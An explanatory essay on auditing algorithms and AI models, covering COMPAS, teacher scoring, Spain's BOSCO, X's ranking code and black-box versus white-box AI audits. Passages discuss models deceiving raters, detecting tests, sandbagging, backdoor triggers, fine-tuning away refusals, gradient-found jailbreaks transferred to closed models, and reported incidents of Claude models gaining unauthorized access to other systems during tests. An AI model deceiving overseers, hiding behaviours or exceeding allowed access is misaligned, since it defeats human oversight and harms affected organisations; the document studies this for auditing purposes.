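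Developers can sometimes correct a language model's mistake either by finding its cause or by training the model further. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which activations were strong when a small Llama model made this mistake, and found some that they had linked to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the model gave the right answer when the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses. Training the model on thousands of decimal comparisons might well have worked too, but the developer wouldn't have learned about the Bible verses or known where else the same problem might cause errors.

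Training can miss a difference between two networks even though its calculation includes every weight. Suppose networks A and B from earlier are trained on the four inputs made of zeros and ones, which both already get exactly right. With squared error, the slope of the loss is then zero for every weight, so gradient descent changes neither network, although their outputs differ for inputs in between. Gradient descent uses only the slopes of the loss on the training examples, which this difference doesn't affect.

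Belrose relies on the preference for simple solutions to deal with such cases. A common way to strengthen that preference is to penalise the sum of the squared weights. Counting the constants, that sum is 10 for A and 6 for B, so the penalty favours B even if the developer wanted A.

It is less clear whether simplicity favours what developers want from a language model. Sam Marks, in another comment on Byrnes's post, agreed with Belrose and Pope that white-box access is a real advantage. But he imagined a model that has learned that its human raters press a thumbs-up button when they are pleased. If the button and the raters' happiness always go together during training, the model could come to aim at either. Marks thought the two aims were about equally simple for a model that knows a lot about the world. He also worried that training would strengthen deception if it earned good ratings,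 for example if a model made subtle errors that led raters to score its work too highly.

Byrnes objected that the argument might not apply to future AI that keeps learning while in use, as people do. A person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Also, if an AI's weights change whenever it learns something, the results of earlier experiments on it may no longer apply. Belrose replied that her argument covers any AI that developers train with white-box methods, and that they can include the continued learning in their experiments. Byrnes expected such an AI to keep learning in more kinds of jobs than any standard set of tests could cover.

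Belrose and Pope have shown that developers have far more control over networks than parents have over their children's brains, but not that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because their argument applies only to hidden plans that make the network perform worse in training. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt found a similar gap in their claim that each generation of AI can help control the next. He accepted the claim if each generation can make its successor share its aims. It doesn't clearly follow if developers can only stop an untrustworthy AI from causing a catastrophe while they use it, since the next AI might do work that nobody can check.

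### What each side should expect to see

The two positions lead to different expectations about models that are more capable than those of 2023:

| | If access and training are enough | If developers also need understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Models become able to fool their raters | They mostly stay honest, because training removes hidden plans | Some learn to deceive, perhaps suddenly, once they can do it well |
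| Models meet situations unlike their training | Good behaviour usually carries over | Some that passed every test behave badly |
| A model misbehaves | More training, with better examples, removes the cause | Training sometimes removes only the symptoms that raters can see |
| Interpretability improves | Developers still change behaviour mainly by training | Developers find serious faults that training had missed |

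A model may behave well in tests whether or not training alone has worked, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it. Its output may give no sign that it can tell, as with Claude Opus 4.6, so developers may need some understanding of its internals to check whether the training worked.

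## What does disclosure achieve when the obstacle is secrecy?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin had seen his scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Loomis wanted to know how the scores were calculated. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, knew but treated the method as a trade secret. The explanation he wanted therefore already existed, unlike a full account of how a language model works.

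### Checking the answers but not the formula

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with three COMPAS scores, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and all three put Loomis at high risk. It also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

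Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check his score without knowing how the program weighed his answers. His expert witness said the judge didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check what went into the score. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including the number of times police had arrested him before (12). He could dispute any answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The court also accepted that the judge had other grounds for the sentencing decision. The vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

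The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report that contains a score must also include written cautions, including that the company has kept the weighting secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. These cautions give a judge reasons to discount the score, but the judge can't tell from them how much to discount it.

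*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found the ruling ironic because the court relied on judges to decide how much weight the score deserved, though they understood the calculation no better than the defence did. Northpointe has replied to its critics that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but the defendant does not get this access.

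Access to the answers used to calculate a score may not be enough, as the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, shows. He noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that he could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. With the formula, he could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score.

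### How often would a form contain a mistake?

The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 answers. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that every answer is right is 0.99^137, or about 0.25. About 75 per cent of forms would therefore contain at least one mistake. Rudin uses this figure to argue against complicated and proprietary models in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*

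Most of those mistakes would not affect the risk score. Northpointe, now called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern an offender's needs, such as treatment or training, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 answers. The same calculation gives 23 per cent with 26 answers and 6 per cent with six. The higher figure is probably closer, because the company's guide describes inputs, such as "history of violence", that each combine several answers.

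The 1 per cent error rate is an assumption, and some mistakes would be too small to change a score. But the tool is so widely used that even a few per cent of wrong scores would affect many people, and any of them who noticed the mistake would face the same difficulty as Rodríguez.

### What ProPublica could and couldn't infer

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a secret scoring system if they can get enough of its results. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, used a public-records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) matched the scores with court records to see who was arrested again within two years.

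COMPAS was about equally accurate overall for black and white defendants, but it tended to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, against 28 per cent of black defendants. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. The dispute was partly about which kind of error rate matters, and both kinds could be calculated without the formula.

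ProPublica's other main finding depended more on what the formula looked like. Its reporters fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, records and later arrests. This suggested that COMPAS used race or a proxy for it.

Rudin objects that a model can closely imitate a scoring formula while using different inputs. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce many results of a formula that uses only age and criminal record. A defendant who treated the imitation as an explanation would wrongly believe that the formula had counted his race against him.

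The treatment of age shows how this might have happened in Broward County. The median black defendant was 27 at the time of assessment and the median white defendant 33, and younger people get higher scores. ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Both medians fall in the middle band, where the model doesn't adjust for differences in age. If scores fall between 27 and 33, the model may attribute some of that fall to race. Rudin and colleagues at first wrongly described the model as assuming that the score changes with age in a straight line. The journal version, Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), states more cautiously that ProPublica assumed a specific form for the effect of age.

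### Rebuilding COMPAS from its results

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the real effect of age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violence score, without the values of the weights:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Some people in the data had no earlier record, so their age at first arrest was their current age. If their other answers were also the least risky possible, only age could affect their scores. They should have the lowest score for their age, and according to the guide's formula, those scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

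The lowest scores at each age lay on a bent line. The lowest violence score fell by about 0.2 points per year of age up to 22, by 0.07 points per year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that. The general score also fell fastest among the young, by 0.056 points per year up to 33. At that rate, the gap between the two median ages corresponds to about a third of a point, which falls entirely within ProPublica's middle band.

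The researchers then subtracted the effect of age from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder using criminal records, with and without race. For the general score, one method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Since adding race hardly improved the predictions, they concluded that COMPAS probably depends only weakly on race once age and criminal record are taken into account.

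That conclusion is tentative because the researchers had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, which might be related to race, and only the company could confirm their guesses. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description, and that the guide wasn't meant to cover the mathematical treatment of each variable. It also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they counted arrests instead, they found a clearer pattern. Several years of argument were about details that the company could have settled by publishing a page of explanation.

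The same page would have explained some puzzling scores. One man with 40 prior charges, including armed robbery, received the lowest possible violence score. Outsiders can't tell whether someone entered his record wrongly or the formula gives such a record little weight. Another man, charged with kidnapping but with no earlier record, also got the lowest score because COMPAS leaves out the current charge. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider that charge separately.

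Publication would not settle whether the score is fair. Rudin and colleagues tested a completely transparent rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, because the black defendants were younger on average. People can reasonably disagree about whether courts should use age at all, but with a transparent rule they can see exactly how age is used.

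In its reply, Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, applied to a small set of transformed variables. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. By 2020 the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

### Houston's teachers and Spain's electricity discount

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by EVAAS, a commercial system that estimates how much each teacher improves students' test scores compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district. For several years student performance made up half of a teacher's rating, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

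The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that the teachers had no fair chance to challenge their scores (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, 2017). The district admitted that it never checked SAS's results and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it.

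The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to reproduce their scores "down to the last decimal point". The judge answered that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places and that a hundredth of a point could change a rating (reprinted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). For example, a teacher at −2.00 was "below" average, and one at −2.01 was "well below".

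Publishing the code might not have helped an individual teacher much. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. A teacher's score depends on the results of her own students and of all the students with whom SAS compares them, so checking it would require many other people's records as well as the software. The judge suggested that if an agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy rather than make the vendor reveal its secrets.

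The October 2017 settlement followed that approach, protecting teachers without showing them the code. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that, according to the teachers' union federation AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores.

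The Spanish government program BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify for a discount on their electricity bills as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the program's source code, and the ministry refused. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the government's reliance on intellectual property an excuse. Spain's Supreme Court weighed the competing interests in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (11 September 2025) and ruled that the ministry should provide the code.

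Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* explains that access lets people audit such programs and find errors. BOSCO is unusually well suited to this because public rules already determine who should get the discount, so a programmer can compare the code with those rules line by line. If the rules allow incomes up to and including a limit, but the code accepts only incomes below it, a single wrong symbol affects every household exactly at the limit. The programmer can find that mistake without anyone's private data. An applicant checking her own refusal would also need to know what information the program had about her.

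| | What was secret | What disclosure would make possible | What else the person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | How COMPAS weighs the answers | Recalculating his own score | The remaining answers on his form |
| A Houston teacher | The EVAAS software | Looking for faults in the method | Test records of many other students |
| Civio | BOSCO's source code | Comparing the program with the law | Nothing, to find a general error |

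### Published code without the model

Asking for the source code made sense in Spain because it contains BOSCO's rules. The source code of a recommendation system that learns from data would reveal less, because most of what determines its recommendations is in the parameters it learns.

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published code for the system that chooses which posts users see. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that key parameters, lists of input features, the model's weights and the data were missing or abstracted. The company did reveal some numbers from its ranking formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* lists them in a table. A formula of this kind takes a neural network's predictions of how likely a user is to react to a post in various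 ways and multiplies each probability by a fixed number.

Suppose the ranking formula counts a reply ten times as much as a like. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and ranks higher. Readers of the formula learn that the company values replies, but they can't work out which posts benefit, because that depends on the network's predictions.

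The hand-written parts of the code were easier to use. Readers quickly found code that boosted posts from verified users. People more or less knew about the boost already, but the NYU researchers thought written evidence might matter to regulators, who could treat the boosted posts as paid advertising.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Later that month X released a new version, which used a transformer based on the Grok language model in place of hand-written rules (PPC Land, *X exposes algorithm secrets*). The computer scientist John Thickstun called the release "redacted" and worried that it gave only a pretence of transparency (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

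The change of design makes the code less informative, even if X publishes all of it. A hand-written rule that favours some accounts is visible in the code, but a transformer's learned preferences are in its weights. Publishing the weights would let outsiders run experiments on the model, though they would still need realistic posts and user histories, most of which X can't publish without exposing its users.

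### The case for keeping secrets

The most common argument for secrecy is commercial. An executive of equivant, quoted in Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, called the company's algorithms the key to its product and a core piece of its business. Rudin and colleagues grant that Northpointe spent years on sociological research and that protecting such work encourages companies to do it. But they argue that criminal justice doesn't need this incentive, since academics will build risk scores anyway and simple public ones predict about as well.

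That answer applies only in fields where free alternatives exist. Patents apply more broadly, because they require inventors to publish their inventions in exchange for a temporary monopoly. A government buying a system can also make access to its workings a condition of the contract. Houston's school district bought teacher scores it could not check and used them to decide who kept their jobs. European courts have also had to weigh trade secrets against people's right to information about automated decisions.

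A second worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy, which is what lenders want. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues more modestly that social media platforms can detect manipulation and adjust their systems to resist it.

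How well these replies work depends on the input. Nobody can game a formula by changing his age or past arrests. But COMPAS also uses a defendant's answer to a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. A defendant who knew the weights could choose his answer to suit them, though he can probably guess which answer looks better without knowing them. The case for secrecy is much stronger for systems that catch fraud or spam, because they have to rely on clues that cheats could avoid if they knew them. That would justify withholding the clues from the public, but not from a court or an inspector.

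Another argument for secrecy is security, since attackers who read a program's code may find flaws in it. But people who want to fix those flaws may find them too, and an agency can publish the rules by which it makes decisions while withholding passwords and network details. The argument is stronger for the weights of a very capable language model, because anyone who has them can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. That is a reason to withhold the weights, but not every fact about how the developer built and tested the model.

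### Why a simple secret rewards complexity

Rudin observes that rivals can easily copy a simple model, a problem that none of these replies addresses. The bank's points system from earlier, for example, gives applicants a fixed number of points for each of four advantages, such as a job or savings. A rival who can submit invented applicants and see their totals can copy the system using only five applicants, one with none of the advantages and one with each advantage alone. If the bank reveals only whether it would approve the loan, the rival can still copy every decision by trying all 16 possible combinations of advantages.

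The loan network described earlier has 12,301 adjustable numbers, so five queries would reveal almost nothing about it. Its owner can let customers use it freely with much less fear that someone will copy it. The extra complexity gives the owner some protection even if it doesn't improve accuracy, whereas a company with a simple formula has to restrict access or rely on the law.

Companies that charge for each prediction also have this incentive, because they could lose their income if customers learned that a rule on an index card predicted just as well. Rudin adds that sellers don't suffer the consequences of errors. For example, a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake on a long form, without any effect on the company that designed it.

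This explains why companies might prefer complexity, but it isn't evidence that any particular company made its model complex for that reason. By Northpointe's account, COMPAS used a fairly simple formula, which the company protected through secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin proposes that public bodies pay developers a lump sum for a model and then release it, so that developers would no longer lose anything by making the model easy to copy.

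### What AI developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure for large AI models is an index that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have compiled since 2023. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 indicators. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how the company distributes it and monitors its use. The researchers showed the companies their scores before publication and considered their responses.

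The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and rose to 58 in 2024. It fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers, and three of them, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, took the top three places. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid a low score but see little advantage in a high one.

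The scores partly measure effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to update them scored considerably higher. The average can also change because the researchers assess different companies or revise the indicators, so the fall since 2024 doesn't show that each company became more secretive by that amount.

A company could score well on the index and still be unable to explain any of its model's answers, since most of the index covers outside-the-box information. Much of that information is hard to get without disclosure. For example, if a developer publishes a list of its training data, outsiders can check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test it passed. They would struggle to work this out from the weights.

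## What can an auditor learn from outputs alone, and what does inside access add?

ProPublica's reporters could study only the scores that COMPAS had already given to real defendants. An auditor with black-box access can also choose the inputs. She might submit 1,000 job applications to a hiring tool twice, changing only the applicant's sex the second time. If the tool always gives identical applications the same recommendation, a single changed recommendation shows that it uses sex directly. If nothing changes, the tool may still disadvantage women through something correlated with sex, such as employment gaps. She therefore also needs to compare its results for the men and women who actually apply.

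### Testing a hiring tool

New York City requires the second comparison. Since 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must report the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, along with impact ratios, which divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Cen and Alur (2024) use this law in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* to show how an audit can work as a statistical test.

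They write a requirement as a function g of the algorithm f, and call f compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. If a law allowed a gap of at most η between the selection rates s₁ and s₂ of two groups, the requirement would be:

g(f) = |s₁ − s₂| − η

The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the law allows no gap between men and women, and she presumes that the tool complies. The tool recommends 80 of 200 men (40 per cent) and 60 of 200 women (30 per cent), an impact ratio of 0.75. If it selected men and women at the same rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly faulting a compliant tool would find this one non-compliant. If it had recommended 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the rates would be the same, but chance would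 produce such a gap about 30 per cent of the time, so she would have to let the tool pass.

An employer who expects a bad result therefore has a reason to hand over few records, and Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't say what period the records must cover. The city also forbids auditors to guess missing details, so an applicant who never stated her sex is left out of the comparison by sex.

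Reversing the presumption would give employers a reason to want larger samples. Suppose an employer had to show that the gap between two groups' selection rates was below 5 percentage points. Even if the tool selected 35 per cent of each group in the sample, the employer would need about 500 applicants from each group to show this.

The law calls for "statistically significant" results but doesn't specify which presumption to test. A test can reject a presumption at some level of significance but can never confirm it. If auditors presume compliance and the tool complies, they shouldn't expect a significant result however much data they collect.

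Cen and Alur doubt that this audit needs more than black-box access, as long as the auditor knows what real applicants are like. The law is about outcomes, and the auditor can estimate their rates by sampling.

### What a clean record leaves open

Sampling works much less well when a requirement concerns the worst case. Suppose a chatbot may not give any answer more harmful than η to any prompt x in a large set S:

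g(f) = (the greatest harm from any x in S) − η

One sufficiently harmful answer proves a violation, but a thousand harmless ones leave the maximum unknown.

The auditor can at least put an upper bound on how often the chatbot fails. Suppose she draws 10,000 prompts at random from its ordinary traffic and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so she can be fairly confident that no more than 3 answers in 10,000 are harmful. At that rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day could still give 300 harmful answers a day.

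Her limit also applies only to prompts like the ones she sampled, and attackers don't choose prompts at random. Someone who tampered with the training data might have taught the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret string of 12 letters. Researchers call this a backdoor. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, and trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 3,000 years. (The two small networks compared earlier posed the same problem, since they differed only at points that the test plan never reached.)

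Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They also point out that an auditor who can only send queries can't test a chatbot's parts separately. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. This matters because the filter offers no protection once somebody has stolen the model's weights. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model why it gave an answer doesn't solve the problem, because its stated reasons tend not to match what produced the answer.

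### What weights and activations add

Casper and colleagues compare the techniques that each kind of access allows. In simplified form:

| What the auditor can do | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and look for harmful inputs by hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients to search for harmful inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Examine and alter activations | No | Yes | No |
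| Train the model further | No | Yes | No |
| Study the training data, code and internal test results | No | No | Yes |

An auditor might read all of a model's weights without learning what data it was trained on, or read all the data and code without being allowed to run the model. There are also many kinds of grey-box access, which reveal part of a model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.

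White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Backpropagation can find slopes for a model's inputs as well as for its weights. To make an image classifier fail, an auditor nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, then repeats the calculation. Without the weights, she would have to estimate those directions from many queries. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words, but a program can use the slopes to decide which substitutions to try. Such programs often find strings that look like gibberish and that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

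Auditors can sometimes get this benefit without inside access to the model they are auditing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a white-box search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

With white-box access, an auditor can also alter the activations directly. If a model has a backdoor, she may be able to put it in the state that the secret string would cause, without having to guess the string. A model that behaves well despite such changes deserves more confidence than one that has only passed tests with ordinary prompts. If the model behaves badly, though, she has to check whether any real input could put it in that state.

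The interpretability methods described earlier may also help an auditor rule something out. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. By querying the chatbot, she can only collect examples and look for signs of pandering. With access to its activations, she can train a classifier on them to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the chatbot has nothing to base the pandering on. I doubt auditors would often get such a clear result, because a model that can follow a conversation will usually keep track of what the user has said. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the information affects the answers.

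An auditor who can train the model further can look for abilities that don't appear in its usual behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. A model's refusals in ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence of what a thief could do with its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, so auditors can do part of this work through a commercial service.

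### What data and documents add

Outside-the-box access saves auditors time. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work for fine-tuning a model, and an auditor who has those settings doesn't need to repeat the search. If she also has the company's internal test results, she can concentrate on what the company didn't test.

Knowing how developers made a model can help an auditor decide where to look for faults. If the people who rated its answers came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to training data can also help settle whether a developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

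Documents may also show why developers made a choice and what they did after a bad test result. An auditor couldn't determine from a complete copy of the weights whether anyone had ignored a warning.

### Why queries are the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always be able to query the model, though they agree that auditors sometimes need more access. Their main reason is that the same training data can produce many models, depending on the starting weights, design and settings, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. An auditor who has the data, the training procedure or the untrained design, but no access to the finished model, has only clues to how that model behaves.

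Inside access can give an auditor valuable clues. Around 2017, a formula in Facebook's News Feed began giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. An auditor who read the formula might have questioned it earlier, but would have had to look at what the feed showed people to find out how much harm it did.

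Cen and Alur compare auditing a model through black-box access with crash-testing a car, and auditing it through its weights with inspecting each of the car's components. A crash test reveals few trade secrets. The same test works for different designs, so auditors don't have to start again when a developer changes the model. They can also run it before release and try situations that haven't arisen yet.

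Black-box tests of an AI system don't guarantee that it will behave the same way in practice. A company could let the auditor query a different version from the one its customers use, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Cen and Alur claim that the tests do offer this guarantee, whereas human recruiters could hide their real preferences from an auditor, but they also list the problem of companies switching versions as a subject for future work. Dealing with models that can detect tests may require access to activations, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

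The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Google went further than either paper in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on a draft of the AI Act. Casper and colleagues quote its claim that there would "always be better methods", such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. Google had a point about source code, which contains little of what a trained model has learned, but that doesn't count against giving auditors access to weights or training data.

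### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can compare auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or programs to find it. In an experiment of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Four teams are too few to separate the effects of access, skill and luck. To learn whether the weights are useful on their own, an experimenter would also need to give some teams the weights without the training data, and others the data without the weights. Training data can help a great deal when the behaviour was planted by training the model on documents that describe it, a method Sheshadri and colleagues adapted from earlier Anthropic research. A team that can search those documents may find the behaviour described there, which it couldn't do if a real model had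 developed an unwanted aim that nobody had written down.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using an AI agent in place of human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version learned one behaviour, either from documents about it or from example conversations, and was then trained by one of two methods not to confess. This gave 56 models, one for each combination.

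The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best results came from tools that had a second model write many varied prompts:

| Method added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
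|---|---|
| Give the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply and let it continue | 51.6% |

These methods need no weights or activations. Without the second model, none of them did better than ordinary chat.

Tools that used the models' internals did less well. When models had learned a behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which changed activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest, reduced success across all the models from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

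Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't distinguish that evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more capable agent or a human expert might get more out of the same tools.

These results count against the idea that inside access always makes an audit better, but they address only part of Casper and colleagues' case. The internal tools read or altered activations, but the agent couldn't use gradients to search for prompts, train the models further or read their training data. Its black-box tools also gave it more control than a chatbot customer, who usually can't leave the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply.

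Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their real ability. Even an auditor with full access to a model and its developer's records may miss a behaviour that someone has hidden.

### What withheld documents changed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The public version of the August 2026 report is 186 pages long, but some specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring appear only in the unredacted version, according to a security blogger's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

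METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, including a section on the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

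The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Reading what the company had withheld changed their view of its safeguards, even though they ran no new tests of the models and had no access to the weights.

In an earlier review, outside tests helped Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) saw additional private material and judged the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations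 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A company may also learn something by preparing records for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

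### How much access to give

Companies worry that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give access in stages. An auditor could develop her tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. She could have what they call de facto white-box access, which would let her run any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. For unrestricted access, she could work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Remote access needs care because some results, such as weights multiplied by activations, might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. The company would need a way to challenge a request, and someone would have to settle any dispute.

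Cen and Alur would choose the level of access based on the question the audit has to answer. Once an auditor has fixed the requirement, the presumption and the errors she will tolerate, she can work out what evidence she needs. This approach works better for New York's hiring law than for an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, where nobody knows in advance what the evidence will look like.

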